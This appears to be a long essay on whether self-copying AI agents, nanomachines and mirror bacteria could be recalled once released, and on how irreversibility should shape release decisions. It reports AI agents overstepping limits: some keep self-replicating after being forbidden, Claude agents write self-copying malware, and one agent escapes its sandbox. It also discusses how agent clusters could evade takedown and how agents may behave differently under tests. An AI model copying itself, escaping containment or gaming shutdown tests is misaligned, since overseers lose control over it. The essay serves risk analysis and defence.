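Powerful processors are also scarce and expensive, so their owners tend to know what the processors are being used for. At the prices in Palisade's study, renting a pair of H100s costs between $44,000 and $70,000 a year. An agent that rents them has to keep earning that much, and if it steals access instead, the owner is left with an unexplained bill. Conficker, by contrast, caused its victims so little trouble that they could ignore it for years.

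An agent could avoid these costs by running a small model on home devices, but models that small aren't yet very good at finding new ways into computers. This weakness is probably the defenders' greatest advantage, and it will shrink as small models improve unless the security of cheap devices also improves.

Some of the best ways to protect home devices are old. Anthropic suggests that Internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem. Engadget reports that this worked very well against Mirai, the network of hijacked cameras and routers. In a test of the method that Delft University researchers published in 2019, a Dutch provider quarantined infected customers and 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, while emails alone had no measurable effect.

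Between 58% and 74% of the infections in that test disappeared even when nobody told the customers about them. Restarting a device wiped Mirai from its memory, and people restart their routers for many reasons. An AI agent that saved itself to disk would survive a restart, so quarantine might work less well against it. Still, the comparison with Conficker is encouraging, because losing internet access gives customers a reason to act that an infected computer usually doesn't.

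Britain has also banned easily guessable default passwords on connected devices. Such a law protects new devices before anything infects them, but not those already in people's homes. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech told Engadget that rogue agents would also struggle to get into well-protected devices. He expects the defence against AI worms to consist mostly of patching, isolating devices and choosing good passwords, which people have long known they should do.

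Safeguards inside the models are less promising. Chris Canal, whose company tests models, told Engadget that there was "nothing robust so far" that would stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. But defenders can use stronger models than the agents they are fighting, and run them legally in large data centres. These models could find flaws and write patches before an attacker exploited the flaws. The patches would help most where someone is responsible for installing them. No one is responsible for patching a forgotten television box, and in many countries it would be illegal for a defender's AI to break in and repair it without permission.

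Clark expects an Internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release defenders of their own. In August 2003 somebody released a simple defender, the Welchia worm, which entered Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. But Welchia produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, and administrators had to remove it too.

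### METR's hidden clusters

METR argued in 2024 that once AI agents had set up clusters of computers hidden from the authorities, shutting down all the clusters would be impractical. In this scenario, the agents could earn money, buy or rent processors in many places, and disguise what the processors were used for. The authorities might find some clusters, but agents on the others would keep running and pay for replacements.

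A small cluster would be fairly easy to hide. A hundred H100s draw about 70 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as 60 American homes. Plenty of ordinary businesses use that much. Police have spent decades looking for indoor cannabis farms, which also use a lot of electricity and give off heat, without finding them all.

But hidden clusters, like cannabis farms, would need people to run them. Someone would have to sign the lease, accept deliveries, replace broken parts and let in the electrician. Ten thousand processors in clusters of a hundred would need a hundred premises and probably dozens of people, any of whom might talk to the police. Renting from small hosting companies would avoid much of this work, but each company would have a customer record and could switch the machines off.

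The authorities also don't need to find every cluster at once. Suppose each cluster lasts a year before they find it, and earns enough to set up a new one every six months. R is then 2, and METR is right that raids alone will not eliminate the population unless they become at least twice as fast. If a cluster needs 18 months to pay for a new one, R is about 0.67, and the population dies out even if the authorities find clusters no faster. The population's survival depends as much on how quickly clusters earn money as on how long they stay hidden.

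Investigators who seized a cluster could also run the captured agent repeatedly on an isolated computer to learn how it chose locations, disguised payments and contacted other copies. A careful population might limit what each copy knew about the others. But copies with the same weights and instructions would probably share many habits, so studying one could help investigators find the rest.

METR's conclusion therefore seems plausible mainly for a population that earns plenty of money and has willing human helpers. Nobody has shown that agents can earn that much without help, and the agents that copied themselves in experiments used machines the researchers supplied.

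### Nuclear explosions and other emergency measures

If ordinary methods failed against a population that threatened humanity, governments might consider much more drastic ones. Vermeer (2025) assessed several for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. He doesn't give numerical odds of success, so the last column of the table summarises his reasoning.

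| Measure | Intended effect | Likely damage | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage computers and power grids on the ground | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Very doubtful; buildings protect much of the equipment inside them |
| Withdrawing the routes that connect networks | Most of the Internet becomes unreachable | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | Doubtful; it needs control of nearly all the main network companies, many of them abroad |
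| Shutting down the root name servers | Computers can no longer look up Internet names | Much the same, after about a day | Easier to carry out, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Traffic between networks and continents slows or stops | Much the same, with some regions cut off completely | A full shutdown is infeasible; a partial one could slow the AI |
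| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | Overloaded computers, and a second replicator to remove | Unknown; the AI might defeat them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | AI tools find the rogue AI and delete it | The tools might also escape control | Speculative, though AI tools look more promising than the other measures |

The electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would be strongest directly below each blast. At full strength, they could produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, and many data centres resemble such buildings. Vermeer estimates that covering just the mainland United States with fields above three-quarters of full strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take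 about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Other nuclear powers would have trouble telling this from the start of a nuclear attack. It also isn't clear when the plan would make sense. If people knew which buildings held the copies, they could cut the power to those buildings, as Vermeer suggests. Otherwise, they would have to disable much of the world's electrical equipment, which would help only if it harmed the copies more than the people looking for them.

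Shutting down the Internet would do less physical damage. The root name servers are the simplest target, because nine of their twelve operators have headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Cutting cables is much harder, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

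None of these shutdowns would delete any copies. They would slow the spread, but people would have to organise the clean-up without the Internet. A pause is only useful if people clean and patch machines while it lasts. Code Red stopped spreading for about ten days every month and came back each time. A shutdown would stop models split across computers in several homes and agents that depend on a commercial provider, but a complete copy in a data centre could keep running until the Internet came back.

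Digital vermin would be something close to artificial life, since Vermeer imagines them copying, changing and spreading into new computing environments. He would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Governments that released vermin without a switch could end up having to remove both the vermin and the rogue AI.

A hunter/killer AI raises a similar problem. It would have to be free enough to beat an adaptable opponent but restricted enough for people to control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. He suggests that extra computing power might make up for the restrictions, since the hunter could legally use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find processors wherever it could. This seems the strongest idea in his paper, but it would not work if the rogue AI had comparable resources, and nobody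 has tried it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. He considers an extreme case, an AI that threatens humanity and can function without human maintainers, so his conclusion doesn't imply that people would struggle to remove the much weaker agents in today's experiments. He also leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks, which would probably be the main response in a less extreme case.

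RAND also ran exercises to see how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played senior members of the US government. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computers. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then. They had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems.

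This pessimism is partly a result of RAND's scenario, which had already placed the agents all over the world. The disagreement over who was responsible is more informative. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. A government that suspects a rival of an attack is unlikely to share its network records with it, even if both countries are victims of the same replicator.

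### People who would want to keep it

A population of AI agents might have owners, customers and defenders who want to keep it. During the smallpox campaign, some people refused vaccination, in some cases for religious reasons, but hardly anyone wanted to keep the virus.

Some people would have a financial reason to keep the population running. Criminals might hire the agents, and hosting companies would collect rent from them. Governments sometimes tolerate profitable crime if the victims live elsewhere. In 2014, US prosecutors charged the Russian they believed was running the GameOver Zeus botnet, but he was still free ten years later. A self-copying agent could also do cheap, legal work for thousands of small businesses, whose owners would object to losing a useful service because other copies had caused trouble.

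Businesses could also depend on the same open-weight model as the harmful agents, since it might power many ordinary products. If websites stopped distributing the model, or security programs deleted it wherever they found it, some of those products would break too. Hospitals already delay software patches because an interruption could harm patients. They would probably be even slower to remove an AI system that staff used every hour, especially if they had stopped training people to do its work.

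Other people might oppose removal for the agents' own sake. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Only OpenAI could bring that model back. If users had been able to download a self-copying agent with the same personality, some would surely have kept it whatever any company or government decided.

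Whether deleting the agents would be wrong would depend on whether they can have experiences that are good or bad for them. If they can, deleting a million copies could be a serious wrong. But if every new copy brought a right to more computing power, a replicator could claim as much as it liked by copying itself. Pausing the agents and storing one copy might satisfy both sides for a while, since it would stop the harm without destroying the last example, but the stored copy could be used to start the population again.

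Even a small minority could defeat an eradication campaign. Suppose 99.9% of a million people who hold copies agree to delete them. The other thousand still have working copies, and any one of them could restart the population by accident, out of sympathy or for money. Suppression is a much more realistic aim because it needs only enough people to cooperate to keep R below 1.

### Irreversible in which sense?

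Releasing the agents seen in experiments so far would probably not be irreversible, if "irreversible" means that no available method can remove every copy. Providers could cut off agents that use commercial models, and data-centre owners could switch off the machines running open-weight agents. Neglected home devices are the hardest case. The Conficker worm survived on similarly neglected computers for years, but its numbers fell even where clean-up campaigns failed, partly because people replaced their old computers with ones it couldn't infect. An adaptable agent might learn to infect the replacements, and its numbers might then not fall. Nobody has shown that an agent small enough to run on such devices can do this, though it may become possible as small models improve.

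If a release proved irreversible, it would more likely be because people were unwilling to accept the expense and disruption of removing the population than because they were unable to remove it. Conficker's opponents gave up on posting CDs, a modest expense compared with shutting down the Internet for a week. If a population did only slight damage, governments would probably settle for blocking its traffic and protecting important networks. They would be more willing to remove it if it did severe damage, but by then it might have spread so far that removal had become more expensive and disruptive. The first weeks after a release are therefore especially valuable, because removal is easiest while the harm is still too small to make anyone want to attempt it.

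The design of a replicator based on an open-weight model would almost certainly outlast any clean-up. The model would still be on public websites and private disks, and somebody would probably have kept the prompts and the agent program. But the population could return only if a restarted copy found machines it could infect. The Slammer worm's code still exists, for example, but few vulnerable servers are left. An AI agent's design could remain dangerous for longer, since somebody could combine the same prompts and agent program with a newer model that can break into newer machines.

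## Self-copying matter: nanomachines, synthetic cells and mirror bacteria

Unlike an AI agent, which needs computers and electricity, a physical replicator might need nothing from people. It would feed on its surroundings, and wind, water and animals could spread it. A software patch can protect a million computers overnight, but there is no equivalent for protecting soil or wild birds.

A physical replicator would also copy itself more slowly than a computer worm like Slammer, because copying a small file takes almost no material or energy. A bacterium has to collect its own weight in the right chemicals for each copy, and even *E. coli*, the standard laboratory species, needs about 20 minutes to divide in ideal conditions.

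### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by positioning molecules one at a time. He imagined one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion (2³⁶). In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

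He was more worried about replicators that could find their own chemicals. Just as aircraft fly faster than birds, artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem.

Self-copying machines would probably take longer than days to consume the biosphere. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that turning living matter into machines would release a great deal of heat. A population slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months. A faster one would warm it more and so be easier to detect, but people would still have to find a way to stop it.

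Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could. He argued that its "fingers" would be too fat to handle individual atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that the molecular machinery in cells already positions molecules precisely. Cells prove that microscopic things can copy themselves, but they don't prove that a tougher version, able to consume a much wider range of materials, is possible.

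Freitas and Merkle agree that a replicator living off the natural environment would be dangerous, but see no need to make one. A replicating factory in a controlled environment could produce useful products, such as medical devices, that don't copy themselves. These devices would be simpler and smaller than self-copying ones.

They recommend two main safeguards for the factory's own machines. People could transmit the instructions from outside, so that no machine held a complete plan of itself. In von Neumann's scheme, this would mean that people kept the tape. Or people could make the machines depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. For machines that do carry their own plan, the guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to write add a third safeguard, which is to encrypt the plan so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense. This would prevent the machines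 from evolving.

These safeguards work against accidents, but someone who wants a free-living replicator can leave them out. Freitas and Merkle would make that illegal, and they expect defences like those we have against harmful organisms to deal with anyone who broke the law. They also point out that people have always lived with replicators and depend on many of them, including yeast, crops and cattle. But predators and diseases limit the numbers of these replicators, so our experience with them is a poor guide to one that has neither.

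Drexler himself came to think an accident was unlikely. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he argued that useful nanotechnology does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its machines in fixed positions and supply them with purified chemicals. To survive in the wild, the machines would also have to find raw materials, break them down, sort the pieces and power themselves. These abilities would not make the factory work better, so nobody would add them by mistake. Drexler and Phoenix still thought somebody might build a free-living replicator on purpose, but they considered new weapons a more pressing danger.

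### Frog cells and minimal cells

Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells that swim in a dish. In 2021 their makers reported that xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots. The copying usually stopped after one or two generations, or after at most four with a C-shaped design suggested by an AI program. The researchers had to supply the loose cells, which xenobots would not find in a pond. Xenobots also don't pass on variations that selection could act on, so they do not qualify as artificial life.

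Synthetic cells come closer. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. The team designed the genome on a computer and made it chemically, but had to put it into an existing cell to get a living bacterium. The bacterium needs a nutrient-rich laboratory broth and would be unlikely to survive outdoors.

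But weakness is not a permanent safeguard, because a cell can evolve. Another team found that a version of this cell lost more than half its fitness when researchers removed the other genes, but regained all of it within 2,000 generations in the laboratory, which took less than a year. A synthetic cell that escaped would still meet viruses, predators and immune systems equipped to deal with its molecules, whereas mirror bacteria might not.

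### A bacterium with few enemies

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things make their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has reported making a mirror organism, and ordinary life cannot evolve into one because evolution could not reverse all those molecules step by step.

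Early enthusiasts thought mirror life would be especially safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other life. Church later changed his mind, and in December 2024 he and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). A 299-page technical report accompanied it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. A mirror bacterium's isolation from other life would also protect it from most of the things that kill bacteria.

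Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain how mirror bacteria could escape viruses and predators. Neither is neutral, since Vaughn Cooper signed the warning and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports policy work to prevent mirror life. The most common killers of bacteria are viruses, which put their genes into a cell and use its machinery to make more viruses. A mirror cell's machinery could not read those genes. Single-celled predators might swallow a mirror bacterium, but their enzymes couldn't digest it.

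A shortage of usable food would be the bacterium's great handicap, because most sugars in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Cooper and Sweere expect the shortage to slow mirror bacteria down without starving them. They also expect that mutants better able to use the available food would spread.

Mirror bacteria that grow slowly can still spread if few of them die. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day, and viruses and predators kill them just as fast, so their numbers stay level. Now suppose that 10% of the mirror bacteria divide each day, while cold, hunger and other causes kill 5%. Their numbers grow by 5% a day and double about every two weeks. If those causes kill 15% a day instead, the mirror bacteria die out. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real rates, which would also differ from pond to pond,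 and much of the disagreement about mirror bacteria in the wild is about these rates.

### Infection

The body first detects bacteria through receptors that fit common bacterial molecules. Nearly all of those molecules are chiral, so mirror versions probably wouldn't fit. Antibodies are more adaptable and could in principle recognise a mirror bacterium. But to produce them, the body usually has to cut up the invader's proteins, display the pieces to other immune cells and receive warning signals from the first receptors. The *Science* article, as quoted in a discussion of the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

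Cooper and Sweere compare the likely result with two kinds of inherited immune disorder, each of which disables an important part of these defences. Both kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The bacteria that kill such patients can often attach to human tissue and damage it with specialised molecules. Those molecules would probably not work in mirror form, so a mirror bacterium would have to enter through something like a cut and do harm simply by multiplying. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that the experts at a British government meeting thought nobody knew how far a mirror bacterium's reduced ability to cause disease would offset its ability to evade the immune system.

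Animals and plants also recognise microbes by their chiral molecules, so if the warning is right about people, it is probably right about many other species, including crops.

### Doubts about the warning

Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, agree that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits, but they find some gaps in the argument. For example, the immune system is not completely helpless. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of a mirror amino acid, and a vaccine containing this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. But the response did not involve the immune cells that normally help to organise a defence, and Imperiale and Casadevall would not want to rely on it for survival.

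Imperiale and Casadevall also suggest that mirror microbes may already exist unnoticed, since an estimated 99% of microbes won't grow with current laboratory methods. If so, the living world may be able to cope with them. The idea is worth investigating, but they have no evidence for it, so it offers very little reassurance.

The experts at the British meeting thought that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life were created. Cooper and Sweere are more optimistic about safe research. Scientists can already test individual mirror molecules on immune cells and grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which reproduces the food problem in reverse. These experiments could provide measurements to replace some of the invented numbers in the pond example without making a mirror organism.

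Mirror bacteria could also be useful. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium where speakers hoped for new drugs, antibodies that the body can't easily digest and even mirror silk. Chemists can't yet make some of the most promising of these molecules in bulk, but mirror bacteria could. The WHO thinks better chemistry could supply enough for medical needs, in which case the main practical benefit wouldn't require the dangerous organism.

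John Glass, a biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). Judging by the symposium, he was nearly right.

Estimates of the time left vary, and all are expert guesses about breakthroughs that haven't happened. WHO says at least a decade, two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years, and the British experts expected it to take "at least decades" and thought it might prove impossible. Researchers would first have to assemble an ordinary living cell from its separate molecules, which nobody has done yet.

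### Safeguards and escape rates

Biologists can engineer bacteria to depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, so that an escaped cell starves unless a mutation removes the dependence. A long-standing American guideline allows one survivor in 100 million cells. In 2015, teams led by Farren Isaacs at Yale and George Church at Harvard achieved far lower survival rates by making *E. coli* depend on artificial amino acids. Isaacs's team grew about 100 billion cells and found no survivors.

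If a test of 100 billion cells finds none that can live without the nutrient, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 billion (at 95% confidence). A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so it could contain up to 30 that no longer need the nutrient, and a 100,000-litre industrial tank could contain up to three million. Most of these would presumably die for other reasons if they got out, but one successful line may be enough to found a population.

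A cell with several independent dependencies would need several rare mutations at once to escape, which would greatly reduce the risk. But Cooper and Sweere note that people can deliberately undo the engineering, or later make mirror bacteria without it. Church and Isaacs, two of the people who know most about these safeguards, signed the warning that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created".

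Secure laboratories sometimes fail. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found about 70 cases of human-caused exposure to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, or more than one a year. Most were accidents, and there were probably more cases that went unreported. Imperiale and Casadevall add that the highest level of containment would be impractical for bulk production, the main reason to want mirror bacteria.

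### Rats, rabbits and anthrax

The best evidence about removing an established organism comes from invasive species. By 2020, conservationists had made about 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from islands, and 88% had succeeded. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopters dropped poison over roughly 1,000 square kilometres, and by 2018 the rats were gone. Removal is easier on islands because the sea keeps more animals from arriving. Rats are also large enough for trained dogs to find.

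Eradicating a species is much harder on a continent, though it has sometimes succeeded. An African malaria mosquito reached Brazil around 1930 and spread over some 54,000 square kilometres. Thousands of workers treated its breeding pools and sprayed houses, and they had eliminated it by the end of 1940. They knew where to look because the mosquito had stayed close to people.

In 1950 scientists in Australia released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The survivors' descendants were more resistant, and milder strains of the virus replaced the original. Australia still has around 200 million rabbits. The United States sprayed insecticide for decades to eradicate imported fire ants, but the ants now occupy far more of the country than when the campaign began.

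A microbe is harder to find than any of these. In 1942 British scientists tested anthrax weapons on Gruinard, a Scottish island of about two square kilometres. The island stayed contaminated until a clean-up that began in 1986, when workers sprayed it with 280 tonnes of formaldehyde solution mixed with seawater and removed the most contaminated soil. Treating all of Scotland at the same dose would take about 11 million tonnes. The anthrax had mostly stayed in the ground as dormant spores, whereas mirror bacteria might be growing and spreading.

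Doctors could treat some infected people, since a few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. But antibiotics normally need the immune system's help to clear an infection, and nobody could treat an entire forest with them. Cooper and Sweere compare removing mirror bacteria from the environment to removing "ink dropped in water". Mirror viruses that infect the bacteria might clear a limited area, but in a large, well-mixed population the viruses would die out before infecting every bacterium, because there would be too few hosts left to sustain them.

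People might also notice the bacteria too late to clear them from a small area. The British experts said that current biological surveillance can't detect mirror life, because it works only on molecules with natural handedness. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test, which might help if people knew where to use it. The argument that recall would be impossible seems strong for bacteria that have already spread widely, but weaker for a small colony in one pond, which might die out or be killed by a treatment as crude as the one used on Gruinard.

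### Giving it up in advance

Several advisory bodies have taken up the warning. The experts at the British meeting in January 2025 wanted guidelines to prevent replicating mirror organisms, but opposed a ban on useful mirror molecules. Their notes are not government policy. Imperiale and Casadevall list later discussions in Paris, at the US National Academies and elsewhere, and report a consensus that the risks far outweigh the benefits. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls for "red lines" and proposes a global forum to set them. WHO published its concerns in February 2026 and offered its existing guidance on dangerous research as a basis for national rules.

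In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues urged American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties at once, because these take a long time, and to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback. An international group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing more detailed recommendations. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese research institute in Shenzhen.

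None of these bodies can forbid an experiment. They are also less independent of one another than they look. WHO's account relies heavily on the *Science* article and its technical report, and Sweere's employer provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. A thorough assessment by people who had no part in the original warning would be useful.

They have also not settled where to stop. WHO reports that some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, well before anything could reproduce. Stopping early is safer, but it could also block some of the medical research that nearly everyone wants to continue.

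Even so, the case of mirror bacteria shows that researchers can renounce a replicator before it exists. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had spent years working towards mirror life, and there is still no working copy to steal, leak or keep. With software, by contrast, people began debating computer worms seriously only after worms had got loose, and open-weight models that can copy themselves are already on private disks around the world.

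Giving up the technology is easier here partly because mirror life has no established industry and would take large investments and major advances to create. But research that improves mirror drugs and ordinary synthetic cells will also make mirror bacteria cheaper to create. The UN board expects this to increase the number of people who might try, so the scientists who have given up mirror life will have to persuade others to do the same, including some who are still at school.

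## How permanence should change decisions made beforehand

The biologists working toward mirror bacteria stopped before anyone knew how dangerous the organisms would be. Mistakes that nobody can correct call for more caution beforehand than the usual approach of trying something and fixing problems later, which is often the quickest way to learn. How much more caution is needed depends on what people could learn by waiting and what they would lose.

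### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log an old redwood forest or preserve it. People who preserve the forest can still log it next year, but people who log it can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving the forest therefore has extra value if people expect to learn more about what it's worth. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry, another economist, published a similar result the same year.

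Suppose releasing an AI agent is worth 100 if the agent is safe and −400 if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now is worth 50 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400). Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 90 but reveals whether the agent is safe. The developer then releases it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 81 on average (0.9 × 90). The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

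| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad release is permanent, and waiting reveals the truth | 50 | 81 | Wait |
| The developer can reverse a bad release, at a total loss of 20 | 88 | 81 | Release |
| A bad release is permanent, and waiting teaches nothing | 50 | 41 | Release |
| A bad release is permanent, and a year of tests catches one bad agent in four | 50 | 51 | Wait, just |
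| As in the first row, but waiting halves the benefit | 50 | 45 | Release |

If a release can't be undone, a much smaller chance of a bad outcome is enough to justify waiting. With the figures in the first row, waiting is better if that chance is above about 2.4%. If the developer could reverse a bad release, waiting would be better only if the chance were above 33%.

But permanence alone doesn't justify waiting, because a year in which nobody learns anything only postpones the same risk. The tests don't have to be very good, as the fourth row shows, but they must catch some of the dangerous agents. The developer may learn very little from a test that a dangerous agent can recognise, as Ofria's organisms recognised his.

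As a middle option, a developer can sell access to a model on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and decide later whether to publish the weights. If selling access is worth 95 when the model is safe and −20 when it isn't, its average value is 83.5, slightly more than waiting and much more than an irreversible release. Selling access won't reveal every danger, though, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model with nobody watching.

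Competition makes waiting less attractive. For a hypothetical company that counts everyone's losses but gets none of the benefit if a rival releases the same agent first, waiting is worth 81 if no rival does so and −40 if one does. The company should wait only if it thinks the chance of a rival releasing first is below about 26%, even though everyone would be better off if both companies waited. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer.

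All these numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate, but they are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. For example, two people may agree that a release would be permanent but disagree about whether researchers would learn much from another year of tests.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for such decisions comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. Müller and colleagues quote the rule in their reply to Boudry, openly changing the last few words to cover other kinds of damage, including damage from evolvable AI.

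The Rio rule removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify what to do or how much to spend. Müller and colleagues go much further. They argue that when human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

A rule like that ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If the chance of a bad release in the example were one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.0004, and the rule would still forbid a release worth almost 100. Müller and colleagues could rightly reply that the collapse of society is far worse than −400, so even a tiny chance of it should count for a lot. But that argument weighs the size of a loss against its probability, which the rule doesn't do.

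The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong versions of the principle forbid every available choice, because precautions carry risks too. Holding back a new medicine may protect some people from side effects, but it leaves others to die of the disease, and those deaths are irreversible too. Delaying a strong AI model could similarly leave flaws in hospital software that defenders would have found with it. The last row of the table shows a mild case, in which waiting is the worse choice because the delay destroys half the benefit.

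Sunstein did not reject precaution altogether. He supported special care about irreversible and catastrophic harm, provided that people also count what the precautions cost.

His objection defeats the worst-case version but not the Rio version, which requires only cost-effective measures. A measure that causes a larger permanent loss than it prevents is not cost-effective. Option value also implies that a delay should have a purpose, which the Rio wording leaves out. People who ask for a delay should be able to name what they expect to find out or build in the meantime.

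By this standard, it is easy to justify a rule against releasing agents that take over machines and copy themselves without supervision, because hardly any useful product needs to do that. People can agree to this rule even if they disagree about how near the danger is. An indefinite ban on publishing any model's weights is much harder to justify, because it would mean giving up a great deal, and many of those models could not replicate.

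### Who may copy a system

Reid and colleagues, in their report for the Australian government, divide deployments of AI agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open Internet, where nobody is in charge. At each successive tier, an organisation can apply fewer of the available controls itself. A company can limit copying among its own agents, but it can't decide who rents computers or which devices have passwords.

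Ordinary instructions can lead to unwanted copies. In an experiment described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Claude agents with conflicting jobs wrote self-copying code. The simplest precaution is a fixed limit on the number of copies, enforced by the software that manages the machines. Telling the agent not to make copies is less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some models kept copying themselves after the researchers forbade them to use the cluster's resources. A fixed limit has little effect in normal use, but it could make a service slow or unavailable during a sudden rush of customers.

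Rana and Singh propose a broader check, which they call an "evolvability risk assessment". It covers five properties:

- whether agents can start copies of themselves
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code carry over from one copy to the next
- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting or further training
- whether rewards, markets or attempts at removal favour some versions over others
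- whether the agents can reach the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud accounts or robots

The first four are close to the conditions for evolution by selection, and the fifth affects whether that evolution would stay in a closed system. Rana and Singh argue that the check is urgent, citing Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. Such an agent can change a lot without copying itself, so a test for copying alone would miss the change.

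They propose six conditions for releasing an important agent. Their letter contains no data, so the table compares each condition with evidence from other sources.

| Condition | Evidence on whether it would help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may not acquire cloud computing by themselves | In AISI's tests, models were already good at most steps of renting a machine | A person must approve purchases, even routine ones |
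| Agents may not install themselves without supervision | Palisade's chain of copies reached three new machines from one prompt | Small, because few products need this |
| Makers sign each version and can revoke it | Police cleaned up Emotet and Retadup through the makers' own control systems | Whoever steals or seizes the controls can misuse them |
| Agents run in a sandbox, a closed area of a computer | Mixed, since ROME reached an outside computer from its sandbox | Agents can do less for their owners |
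| Somebody independent logs risky actions | Firewall alerts exposed ROME, whereas OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Storage, staff time and loss of privacy |
| Agents pass shutdown tests chosen in advance | Weak, because agents may behave differently outside the test | Testing time, and perhaps false reassurance |

Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but none contains a number. Most are rules that an auditor could check with a yes or a no, which is arguably more useful. The last is vaguer, because it requires tests to show that an agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations, and nobody can test them all.

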